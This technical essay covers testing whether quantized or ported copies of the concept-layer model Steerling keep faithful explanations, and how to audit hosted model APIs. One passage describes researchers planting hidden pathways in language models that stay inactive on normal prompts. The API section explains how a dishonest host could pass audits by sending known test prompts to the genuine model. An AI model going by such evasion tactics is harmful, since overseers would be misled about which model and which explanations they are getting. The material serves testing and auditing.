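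The table of concept names must also match the order of the weights. *Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026), an independent engineer's account of running Steerling, shows 33,744 rows of embeddings for 33,732 known concepts. The 12 extra rows are probably padding, since 33,744 is the next multiple of 16, a size that suits graphics processors. If a converter shifted the names by one row while removing the padding, every later concept would get its neighbor's name, but the text, activations and contributions would stay the same.

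Explanations also depend on special tokens. Steerling writes a marker at the end of each chunk of text, and Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a chunk before ranking the concepts. A port that hides this marker, as many chat programs do with special tokens, would have to pass the chunk boundaries to the explanation tool separately. Input attribution uses the mask, token 100,280, as its starting point. If a converter gave the mask the wrong number, generation would break too, so someone would probably notice.

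Input attribution is harder to port because it needs gradients, which require a backward pass from the score to the prompt. Programs for running models usually support only forward passes. With a 500-token prompt and 20 steps from mask to word, the standard method takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes. A forward-only port could estimate the gradients by nudging each token slightly at each step, but that takes 20 × 501 = 10,020 forward passes. Masking one token at a time takes only 501 and is still a reasonable measure of importance in Steerling, though it won't give the same numbers.

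Tracing an output to training passages takes far more storage than the model itself. Madsen and colleagues stored about 11 billion passages as vectors of 1,024 numbers, which would take 45 TB at full precision. They compressed each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, or about 704 GB in total. The complete index takes about 808 GB, nearly 50 times as much as the model. The other 100 GB or so is probably mostly the identification numbers stored with the vectors.

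A port could send its query to an index on a server, so users wouldn't need their own copy of the index. To make the query, Guide Labs averages the known, unknown and residual parts of the internal state over a chunk, then translates the result into the index's terms. If Guide Labs just adds the three parts together, their sum is the ordinary internal state, and even a port without concept heads could make the query. The right passage was among the top ten results for 96.8% of 1,000 test queries. But the queries were passages from the index, so this result shows how well the search works, not how well Steerling's states translate.

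### Rebuilding the calculation

Someone re-implementing Steerling's concept layer in a new program needs an exact plan. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) argues that equations make the overall structure hard to see, while ordinary flowcharts leave out the operations. Barbiero draws each array of numbers as a circle with one line, or leg, for each dimension. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Each unjoined leg is a dimension of the result.

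Each diagram translates directly into PyTorch's `einsum` command, and Barbiero's version of Steerling's main components takes 33 lines of code. The notation also makes it easy to see how a port can lose its explanations. Let k be the concept activations, K the concept embeddings and w the row of the output matrix for one token. Two commands then differ only in whether the leg for the concepts, i, stays free:

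`einsum('i,id,d->i', k, K, w)` gives each concept's contribution.

`einsum('i,id,d->', k, K, w)` gives only their total.

If one concept adds 2 points and another subtracts 1, the first command returns (2, −1) and the second returns 1. Fast programs often fuse several steps and keep only the final result, because storing intermediate values takes time. A port could therefore use the concepts correctly but give users no way to see what each one contributed. To avoid this, its programmers can save the activations or calculate the separate contributions when a user asks.

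Barbiero also points out that the diagram makes Steerling's residual visible, so a programmer is less likely to leave it out by mistake. But diagrams of the calculation don't include the concept names, tokenizer or search index, which the programmer has to get from Guide Labs.

A port could also leave out details of how steering works. Madsen and colleagues add a concept's embedding at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. They set the strength separately for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

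To suppress a concept, they also subtract its effect from the token scores, but only for tokens whose scores the concept raises. Suppose a publishing concept raises "journal" by 2 points and lowers "breakpoints" by 1. Subtracting the whole effect would lower "journal" by 2 but raise "breakpoints" by 1. In their example, subtracting the whole effect promoted unrelated words this way.

None of this uses the known head, so a port could steer well even if its explanations didn't work.

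### What users of Steerling can see today

Transformers could not directly load the first version of Guide Labs' package because it doesn't include Steerling's architecture. Guide Labs later published instructions for loading the model through Transformers with a setting that downloads and runs the company's own code. This method keeps the concept layer, but an organization that doesn't allow outside code would still have to write its own version of that code.

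Morishige ran Steerling on a small Nvidia computer in March 2026 and reported that neither llama.cpp nor vLLM, another popular program for running models, worked without changes. Guide Labs' package produced about 3 tokens per second on short outputs and 1.5 on longer ones. Morishige attributes the slow speed partly to missing optimizations and partly to hardware that PyTorch didn't officially support. People who want faster generation have a strong reason to write a port, and they may well leave out anything that slows it down.

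Morishige had no official list of concept names, so he or she worked out from the weights which words each concept promotes, as the known concept alignment test does. Concept 30793, for example, promotes "jokes", "humor" and "satire". Anyone with the weights can recover rough substitutes for names lost in a port this way, though these don't show what activates a concept.

The package also let Morishige read the activations for a sentence about the programming language Python. The strongest concept at the word "popular" was "popular, famous", with an activation of 0.98, and the strongest at "Python" was related to data types. Known concepts supplied only 7–18% of the contributions, and unknown concepts most of the rest. This was a single sentence, but it suggests that even a complete port may give users explanations that consist mostly of unnamed concepts.

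Web demos can show less than the package does. *Steerling-8B Demo*, a community page, displays the order in which the model fills in its masks. The page also explains the concept layer and steering, but its description of the live display doesn't mention concept activations. The fill order alone doesn't show which concepts contributed to a word.

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes Guide Labs' invitation-only platform, which uses an instruction-trained Steerling and can trace outputs to the input and training data. Its explanations apply to the model that Guide Labs runs, so they can't replace a check of someone else's converted copy.

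### Telling rounding noise from a missing part

Two correct programs can get slightly different results from the same weights because they may add numbers in different orders and round after each step. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

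These differences are mostly harmless, although they may occasionally swap two concepts that are almost tied for 32nd place. They should shrink if both programs use 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Errors in the structure of a port remain at any precision, as the table shows for Steerling with its residual on:

| Difference between the port and the original | Token scores | Concept explanation | Effect of higher precision |
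|---|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | Almost the same | Almost the same | Differences shrink |
| Concept heads left out | Almost the same | Missing | None |
| Softmax instead of sigmoid in the known head | Almost the same | Similar order, wrong sizes | None |
| Names shifted by one row | Almost the same | Right numbers, wrong names | None |

Comparing finished texts from a port and the original can exaggerate harmless differences. If Steerling's confidence scores for two masks are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it fills first. Every later prediction then starts from a different text, so the two programs may produce quite different answers. A tester should instead give both programs the same partly masked text and compare their scores and activations before either fills in another word.

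## Testing whether a variant still explains itself

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that a classifier can get nearly every answer right from concepts that mean very little. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a strict concept layer is intact, even though damage to its concepts might be expected to harm its predictions.

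One study examined image classifiers made by adding a concept layer to an already trained network. The network stays frozen, and a final classifier learns to predict the label from the concept scores. The most revealing experiment used Elements, a set of artificial images of objects such as a red striped square, so the researchers knew every object's true shape, color and texture. They tested each concept layer twice, once with its trained final classifier and once with a fixed rule that picks the right class whenever the concepts are right. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be correct about 3% of the time.

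| How the concept layer learned its concepts | Concepts correct | Trained classifier correct | Fixed rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from the task, true labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

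The trained classifier does well because it learns to decode whatever information the concept scores contain. Suppose the network's internal state is (3, 1), and two meaningless "concepts" measure the sum of its numbers, 4, and their difference, 2. Adding these scores and halving gives 3, and subtracting them and halving gives 1, so the classifier can recover the whole state from them. Random concepts also did nearly as well as named ones on ordinary photographs, much like the random strings that Tapli and colleagues used.

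In the last row, 85% of the concept judgments were right, but the fixed rule almost always failed. As with Steerling's concept loss, a good score is easy to get when most concepts are absent. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO was poor at recognizing the concepts that were present.

These concept layers were added after the network was trained, so their faults are probably worse than those of a layer like Steerling's. With quantization, the final step also can't adapt to damaged concepts. Accuracy is least informative when the variant has been retrained or when a residual hides the damage.

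### Six steps and what they cost

The procedure below assumes that the tester can run both models and has text typical of the intended use. The costs are rough estimates for a model of Steerling's size.

| Step | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that explanations exist | Missing concept heads or names, values that never change | Plausible but wrong values | Minutes |
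| 2. Run both models on the same tokens, and the original twice | Differences that come from the test itself | Faults that both models share | A few minutes of processor time |
| 3. Measure explanation match | Concepts that faded, shifted or changed places | Whether either explanation is true | Almost nothing after step 2 |
| 4. Predict the effect of an edit, then make it | Explanations that don't describe the variant's own calculation | Misleading concept names | Minutes to an hour |
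| 5. Check the names on labelled text | Names that no longer fit | Concepts without labels | About two days of labelling for 50 concepts |
| 6. Report the worst and the safety-relevant concepts separately | Damage hidden by averages | Concepts that nobody listed | An hour or two to agree on the list |

### Setting up a fair comparison

For step 1, the tester runs about ten varied texts through the variant and checks that it returns activations, names, contributions and a residual, and that these change with the text. The contributions and residual should also add up to the score, but this only checks the program. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods whose parts add up by construction pass this test automatically. Comparing the top concepts with the original model's also shows whether a converter has shifted the names by a row.

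In step 2, both models get identical tokens, with the same words masked. Duan used 500,000 tokens for Gemma. Each run of Steerling on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under two minutes. Average results may need less text. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan measured a survival rate of 60.7% on 50,000 tokens and 62.4% on 200,000. Testing rare concepts requires specially chosen text.

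Two runs of the original model should give identical results when the program and settings are the same, as they did in Duan's test. The tester should then repeat the run with a different batch size or on different hardware, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Any differences show how much variation to expect from an unaltered model.

Comparisons need another check if they involve something estimated from examples, such as a steering vector or a refitted concept head. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, studied directions calculated as the difference between a model's average internal states on two kinds of prompt. Two halves of the same examples give slightly different directions even in one model. Their expected cosine similarity is about:

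1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of examples of each kind, ρ is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread within each kind, and d is the number of values in the internal state. With 89 examples of each kind, the formula gave 0.982 for a small Qwen model. A published similarity of 0.98 between an original and its copy could therefore fall short of 1 only because of the choice of examples.

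Varshney recommends measuring this similarity between halves inside the quantized model, because rounding may make the estimate noisier. In a simulated 4-bit copy, the two halves had a similarity of 0.980, but the copy's direction had a similarity of only 0.965 to the original's, so the direction had moved. At 8 bits, the similarity to the original was 0.9999. Varshney calls this "no detected movement" rather than preservation, because the test could not detect a shift smaller than about 0.01.

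### Measuring explanation match

For step 3, the tester calculates each concept's correlation between the two models, the measure Duan used for feature survival. The program needs only a few running totals per concept, so the totals for all of Steerling's known concepts fit in a couple of megabytes.

Correlation ignores changes of scale, so the tester should also fit a straight line to the concept's raw scores, before the sigmoid:

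variant's score = a + b × original's score

If b is close to 1 but a is negative, the concept's values have shifted down overall. If b is well below 1, its signal has weakened. If the points scatter widely around the line, the concept has become noisier.

A shift is much easier to repair than a weakened signal. In Varshney's simulated data, a uniform shift left AUC unchanged, but accuracy at a fixed cut-off fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new cut-off recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17–37% of that lost to a weakened signal.

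The tester then measures the overlap between the lists of top concepts that users would see, as Rabbi and colleagues did with the top pixels of two heat maps. Two lists of five that share four concepts contain six distinct concepts, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The tester should report each concept's contribution beside this figure, because replacing one concept with another hardly matters if each contributes 0.01 points. Finally, the tester compares the average concept contribution of the two models, and also compares the known, unknown and residual parts separately.

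### Predicting an edit, then making it

Step 4 tests faithfulness in the variant itself. The tester reads a concept's contribution to a score, removes the concept while holding the residual fixed, and compares the actual change in the score with the predicted change. The last multiplication should run at 32 bits, because bfloat16 stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, and rounding that coarse could hide a small contribution.

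A working copy of Steerling always passes this test, even if its concepts are poor, so a failure suggests a bug in the program. For example, the program might calculate explanations with the original model while the quantized copy generates the text. The drop calculated from the explanation might then be 2.00 points, while the copy's score drops by only 1.60.

Edits that rely on learned weights reveal more about the model. The tester can add a concept's embedding to earlier layers and see whether the variant's text changes as much as the original model's. Making wrong edits as well as correct ones also helps, and *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) does this with image classifiers. If a model bypasses its concepts, correct edits improve its output less and wrong edits harm it less.

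But a weak response can have other causes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes ProbCBM, a design that replaces a concept's embedding with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". If its detector can't recognize the concept, those two vectors are almost identical, and correcting the concept changes very little.

For input attribution, the tester compares each word's predicted effect with the change in score after masking it. Integrated gradients only approximates the effect of masking a single word, so its predictions won't match every change exactly, even in the original model. The tester therefore checks whether predicted and actual changes correlate less well in the copy than in the original. Masking 20 words, one at a time, in each of 100 prompts takes 2,000 forward passes, plus the passes that calculate the predictions.

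A program without gradients may already produce its explanation by masking one word at a time, and repeating those masks would then not test that explanation. The tester can instead mask the five top-ranked words together and compare the drop in score with the drop from masking five random words.

### How far to trust an intervention

An edit can put a model into a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with a wide range of editing methods. The edited model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it does not normally use.

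In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well researchers can detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts, so the models' behavior did not change. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to tell which of 1.4 million edits had depended on them.

A common safeguard is to measure how far the edited state lies from normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such measures did worse than chance at identifying successful edits that used a planted pathway, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. On the other task, their AUCs never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen's own check worked better. It reruns the edited model while keeping every later unit within the range it shows on normal prompts, then measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC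 was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside that range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within it.

This problem can't affect removing a concept at Steerling's concept layer, because only the output matrix comes after it. It could affect steering, which passes through several more layers. It is unclear how often the problem happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, but there the researchers had deliberately kept the search away from the natural route.

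Even an edit with a predictable effect may not improve the answer. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and a residual, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Some of the models were trained to do well once all the concepts were correct, and full correction did help them on average. But 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the predictions were worse than with no corrections, though usually only slightly. A new training penalty cut the share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

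Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting a concept while the residual stays fixed can create a combination that did not occur in training. A radiologist who corrects only "bone spur" could cause the same problem. The tester should therefore make the same partial corrections in the original and the copy, and attribute only the additional harm in the copy to the alteration.

The results of masking tests also depend on what replaces the missing input. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier by how quickly the classifier's score fell as they removed the pixels each method rated most important. The ranking changed with the filler, such as black, noise or a local average. No existing filler they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to normal. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization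 Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat scores from masking tests as complementary evidence, not definitive measures.

Steerling's trained mask should avoid much of this difficulty, provided it still represents missing information in the copy. To check this quickly, the tester can mask an entire prompt and see whether the copy's predictions are still as generic as the original's. For a model without a trained mask, the tester could block attention to part of the input, which is one of four methods that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compares on breast MRI scans.

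### Checking the names on labelled text

Step 5 needs passages that someone has labelled for whether each concept is present. Labelling 40 passages for each of 50 concepts takes about 17 hours at half a minute per judgment. The tester then measures each concept's AUC and how often it enters the top 32 in passages that contain it and in passages that don't.

An AI labeller would be cheaper, but its mistakes may follow a pattern. In the Elements experiment, random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm because they mostly cancelled out during training, but consistent errors, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not. If the same AI labels both the training data and the test data, the model could repeat its mistakes and still pass. A person should check at least a sample of the labels.

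The labelled text should also resemble the text the copy will process. To check this, Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. In their experiments, the more easily the classifier did so, the worse the concepts worked on the new data, with a correlation above 0.9.

People can also judge the names directly. In a study by Madsen and colleagues, people saw a concept's characteristic words and rated how well various names fitted them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. A tester could show reviewers the passages where the variant activates a concept most strongly, along with the correct name and a few names of similar concepts as decoys. If reviewers choose the decoys more often for the variant than for the original, the concept has probably drifted.

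The tester should write the list for step 6 before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can leave out an awkward failure. Atlas sorts its concepts into content, tone, demographics and alignment. The demographic and alignment groups are a natural place to start, together with any concepts that matter to the deployment. The report should also include the worst results among the other concepts. Some of these will look bad by chance, so the tester should measure them again on new text.

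### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic wants to run a 4-bit copy of a model with a concept layer and a residual. The model sorts patients' messages by urgency, and staff use its concepts to see why it marked a message as urgent. The clinic tests 200 concepts. It plans to accept the copy if perplexity rises by no more than 3% and the concepts' mean correlation is at least 0.95.

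| Invented overall results | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Mean correlation with the original | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Average overlap of the top five concepts | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Concept contribution | 88% | 87% |
| Largest error in predicting the removal of a concept | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |

The copy passes both tests, and nothing else in the table looks alarming. But the clinic had listed three concepts that the copy must detect, so the engineer collected 50 messages containing each one. A concept counts as detected if it enters the top 32 anywhere in the message.

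| Invented results for three concepts | Drug interaction | Penicillin allergy | Pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the original | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Messages detected by the original | 46 | 45 | 47 |
| Messages detected by the 4-bit copy | 20 | 27 | 24 |
| With the original's 16-bit concept heads | 21 | 44 | 25 |
| With concept heads refitted to the copy | 24 | 45 | 45 |

The other 197 concepts have an average correlation of 0.97, so these three lower the mean by less than 0.01. They are weak concepts, often expressed in a single phrase in a long message about something else. Losing them has little effect on the text because of the residual.

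The last two rows show where the damage occurred. Detection of "penicillin allergy" recovers with the original's heads, so rounding had damaged the head. Detection of "pregnancy" recovers only after refitting, so the internal state still contains the information, but in a form that the old head misreads. Neither change restores detection of "drug interaction", so the earlier layers have probably lost most of the signal. For each concept, the engineer also tests 50 messages that don't contain it. Every version gives between one and four false alarms, so the refitted heads' extra detections don't come from activating on every message.

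The engineer restores the concept heads to 16 bits and raises the earlier layers to 8 bits. Detection of "drug interaction" returns to 44, and "pregnancy" rises to 46 without refitting. If the engineer had refitted the heads before raising the precision, the states would have changed again and the work might have been wasted. The clinic still has to repeat the whole procedure, because the repaired copy is a new variant.

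### Choosing a remedy

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations are missing, names fit a neighboring concept, or removing a concept doesn't have the predicted effect | Faulty conversion | Correct the program or file |
| Concepts recover with the original's heads | Damaged heads | Store the heads at higher precision |
| Concepts recover only with refitted heads | Shifted internal states | Refit the heads on labelled text |
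| Concepts recover with neither | Lost information | Raise the precision of earlier layers, or alter the model less |
| No affordable repair works | Any of these | Withdraw the claim of transparency |

The engineer can find which layers need more bits by restoring one group of layers at a time, each in a fresh copy, and counting how many failed concepts recover. *HOLE* (2025) lists better calibration data and quantization-aware training as further options. In its test, 8-bit rounding lowered an image model's accuracy only from 96% to 94% but substantially changed the arrangement of the model's internal states.

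A refitted head needs one more check, because it may detect information that the copy no longer uses. The engineer can mask the words that mention pregnancy and see whether this changes the urgency score as well as the concept's activation.

The clinic could withdraw the claim and still use the copy to sort messages, if the copy does that well enough, but it should switch off the concept display, which would otherwise keep producing plausible lists. Alternatively, it could limit the claim to the concepts that passed.

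### Where to set the thresholds

As of December 2026, there appears to be no agreed pass mark for a variant's explanations, and researchers don't agree on a single test of faithfulness. For example, suppose a prompt mentions an election twice, and either mention is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that names only the first mention passes a test that keeps the named words and deletes everything else, but it fails a test that deletes only the named words, because the second mention still produces the answer.

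*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. It argues that faithfulness only requires an explanation to make a true claim about the model, without specifying which claim. A tester has to decide which changes to try, what response counts as success and how to combine the results. Each decision should be justified by how people will use the explanation.

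The intended use of a variant can settle some of these questions. Under US credit rules, for example, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons accurately and may not leave any of them out. If a variant's explanation omits one of those reasons, a high average score across other applicants does not excuse the omission. However, a developer looking for broad patterns in a model's errors could reasonably rely on the average.

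Before running the copy, the tester should choose the largest acceptable loss and collect enough text to detect it. Suppose the clinic will accept losing at most 5% of the original's "drug interaction" detections. If the original detected 60 messages and the copy detects all of them, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true loss is below 5%. The 46 detected messages in the example are too few to show this, even if the copy detects them all.

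Small samples can also make a harmless copy look bad. If the copy misses five messages that the original detected and detects one that the original missed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. If the clinic tests all 200 concepts, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, about ten will fail even when nothing has changed.

### When the original's explanation was wrong

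Matching the original is the wrong goal if the original's own explanation was flawed. A perfect copy of the Elements classifier that learned its concepts from very different images would have a correlation of 1.00 with the original for every concept, but the fixed rule would still get the right answer from those concepts only 21% of the time. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that even a model with well-calibrated confidence in its labels can detect its concepts unreliably.

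For this reason, steps 4 and 5 should start with the original. If "pregnancy" already fails on labelled text there, a copy that fails in the same way is no worse, but its owner still can't claim that the concept works. If the copy's concept differs from the original's and fits the labels better, the old one needs to be restored only if the deployment requires a match.

Explanation match is still useful because it covers far more concepts than anyone can label. The clinic could get labelled messages for only a few concepts, but step 3 compares all of them in one run and shows where more labelling would help most. Steerling's unknown concepts never had labels, so for most of them, comparison with the original may be the only practical way to notice a change in meaning.

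## Who checks the deployed variant

The clinic in the worked example had both models, labelled messages and an engineer who could swap concept heads. Most organizations that run a variant have none of these. Several other parties have usually handled the model first, and any of them could have tested its explanations, but neither custom nor law clearly assigns that job to one of them.

### From the developer to the user

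Llama 3.1 8B shows how a model usually reaches its users. It has no built-in transparency, but people have copied it far more widely than any transparent model. Meta published the weights in July 2024, and within days Neural Magic released a copy with 4-bit weights. Hosting companies run the model on their own machines and sell access through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive answers. A business can build a product on that API, and its customers see only the product.

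| | Can see | Can test | Usually promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original's weights, training data and labels | The original, and any copy it knows about | What the original can do |
| Converter | The weights of the original and the copy | Any difference between the two | A file format, sometimes with benchmark scores |
| Host | The copy it runs and the settings it uses | Anything the copy calculates | A named model at a stated price |
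| Deploying organization | The weights if it runs the model itself, otherwise mostly text | Accuracy on its own cases | What its product does |
| User | The answer and any explanation on the screen | Whether the explanation seems plausible | Nothing |

Converters publish their claims about a copy on its model card, the page that describes a released file. The card for Neural Magic's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2024) gives the copy's "recovery", its score as a percentage of the original's, on five sets of tests. Recovery ranges from 93.0% on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended answers, to 99.7% on the coding test HumanEval. A more recent card, for Red Hat AI's 8-bit copy *Qwen3.5-4B-quantized.w8a8*, also compares scores, such as 94.5% for the original and 94.2% for the copy on school mathematics. Red Hat also publishes a list of "validated" models, for which it measures speed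 and accuracy.

Volunteers who publish converted models often promise less. mlx-community's *Inkling-mlx-4bit* copies the text part of a 975-billion-weight model. Its publisher warns that the parts for images and sound are missing and that nobody has compared its token scores with the original's. ekryski's *Nemotron-H-4B-Base-8K-4bit* includes the conversion command and settings but no results.

None of these scores or warnings concerns explanations. A handful of model cards can't show that no publisher tests explanations, but there seems to be no known example of a quantized copy released with such a test. Claims about an original model can still be repeated for a copy. For example, cahlen's *Steerling-8B Combined LoRA* introduces a community fine-tune of Steerling by describing how unusual Steerling's design is. The design may well survive fine-tuning, but that wouldn't show that the concept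 names still fit.

Some publishers of converted models refer such questions back to the developer. *safmn sr GGUF*, a converted image model, comes with a note that only the numeric representation has changed and that questions about "model capability belong upstream". This is reasonable only if the conversion left the model's capability intact, but changing the numeric representation sometimes alters it.

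In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven each solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although less compressed copies of the same models worked. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights with the same recipe, and every array of weights matched Ollama's file, so the converters had made no mistake in following the recipe. For one model, adding calibration raised the score at three quantization levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. Ollama put no warning on the files' pages and didn't state whether anyone had tested them. Two months later, five of the broken files were still in the library, unchanged.

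Patodiya proposes that libraries run each heavily compressed file on 15 short tasks before publishing it, which takes about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. This check would block a file that can't write code, but not a Steerling port that lacks concept heads. A similar check for explanations could run a few fixed passages through the model and compare the top concepts with a list from the developer, in about the same time.

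### Checking a model behind an API

An organization that uses a hosted model can't inspect the model file. It may not know which copy it is getting, since a host can save money by running a quantized one without saying so. Researchers have therefore developed tests that compare a host's answers with the original model's.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several completions of the same prompts from both models and count the positions at which two completions have the same token. They then calculate:

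distance = (average matches within the original's completions) + (average matches within the host's) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

Suppose the original writes "the old mill" and "the old house", while the host's model writes "a small mill" and "a small house". The completions within each pair match in two words, but completions from different pairs match in only 0.5 words on average. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero over many samples. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the completions between the two sets and recalculates the distance.

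In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models, for less than $1 each. It flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights. Some differed by more than an entirely different model would have.

Text alone may not be enough to detect milder quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that the same test had less than a 20% chance of detecting 8-bit quantization in smaller models. The classifiers they trained to tell the original models' text from the quantized models' text also failed. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three tests reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

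*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gets much better results by using more information. A language model usually picks each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the host reveals the seed that generated the noise, a tester with a trusted copy of the model can add the same noise and see which token the copy would have picked. For example, if the trusted copy gives "glue" a total of 5.2 and "help" 5.1, but the host returned "help", the gap is 0.1, which harmless rounding could explain. Large gaps, or many small ones, suggest that the host is running something else. In a second method, the host sends a compressed version of the model's internal state with each token, and the tester compares it with the trusted copy's.

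| Method | What the tester uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Cai and colleagues) | Text from both models | 49–52% correct on 8-bit copies, where guessing gives 50% |
| Model equality test (Gao and colleagues) | About ten completions per prompt from each model | Typically detected an altered model 77% of the time |
| Shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | The host's tokens and seed, and a trusted copy | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit copies with 300 tokens |
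| Compressed internal states (Karvonen and colleagues) | Extra data from the host, and a trusted copy | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit copies with 2 tokens |

A dishonest host can make detection harder. Cai and colleagues point out that it could recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. It could also use the cheap copy for just a fraction ε of requests. If a share q of the copy's answers contain a recognizable sign, the number of requests needed to catch it with a probability of 1 − δ is about:

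requests = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

If an altered copy of the model answers one request in ten and a third of its answers give it away, it takes about 90 requests to have a 95% chance of catching it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies this calculation to 4-bit copies and finds that the share of answers that give a copy away depends heavily on the model and the prompts.

Honest hosts can also fail these tests, because default instructions, limits on repetition and similar settings change the text a model produces. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this, using 26 honest hosted versions of two models. It relies on the fact that a host's settings shift all its answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that would be unusual for the original under any ordinary settings.

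Developers have begun checking hosts as well. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found that some hosts of Kimi K2 matched its own service only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool use. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot's first check, which sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares its tool use and its reason for ending each answer with Moonshot's results. Moonshot later expanded this into the six checks described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They cover settings, reading text in images, other visual tasks, long mathematical answers, tool use and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before users encounter them.

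### Where output checks stop

Every check of text, tool use or benchmark scores would miss a host that runs Steerling with damaged concept heads. The residual keeps the token scores the same, so the expected distance in the model equality test is zero, and the test would flag this host exactly as often as an honest one. Collecting more completions wouldn't help, and the shared seed wouldn't either, because the host would pick the same tokens as the trusted copy.

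Compressed internal states come closer, but it matters where in the network the host records them. A record of h, the state that feeds the concept layer, would look perfect even if the heads were damaged. If the host instead sent compressed concept activations, a tester could compare them with those from a trusted copy. This would be a small change to Karvonen and colleagues' method, though the method would also need adapting to a model that doesn't write from left to right. The comparison would establish that the host calculates the same explanations as the original, but not whether those explanations are good.

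Output tests are more likely to work on a model with a strict concept layer, but a difference in the text doesn't show that the explanations are wrong, because the host may just have changed a setting.

Most APIs don't return anything that would allow a direct test. Of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, seven returned probabilities for at least some tokens and four returned none. To test explanations, a customer would need the host to return concept contributions, and preferably to accept edits to concepts so the customer could check whether the edits have the predicted effects.

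### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act concentrates its transparency duties on high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applications or sort job applicants. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. These duties apply to the system as sold, so a company that builds a high-risk system around a 4-bit copy of a model must meet them with that copy.

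Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on most of the stand-alone high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not necessarily the model's internal calculation. If the deployer takes those elements from a concept display that quantization has damaged, it could give the person a false reason, and the person couldn't tell.

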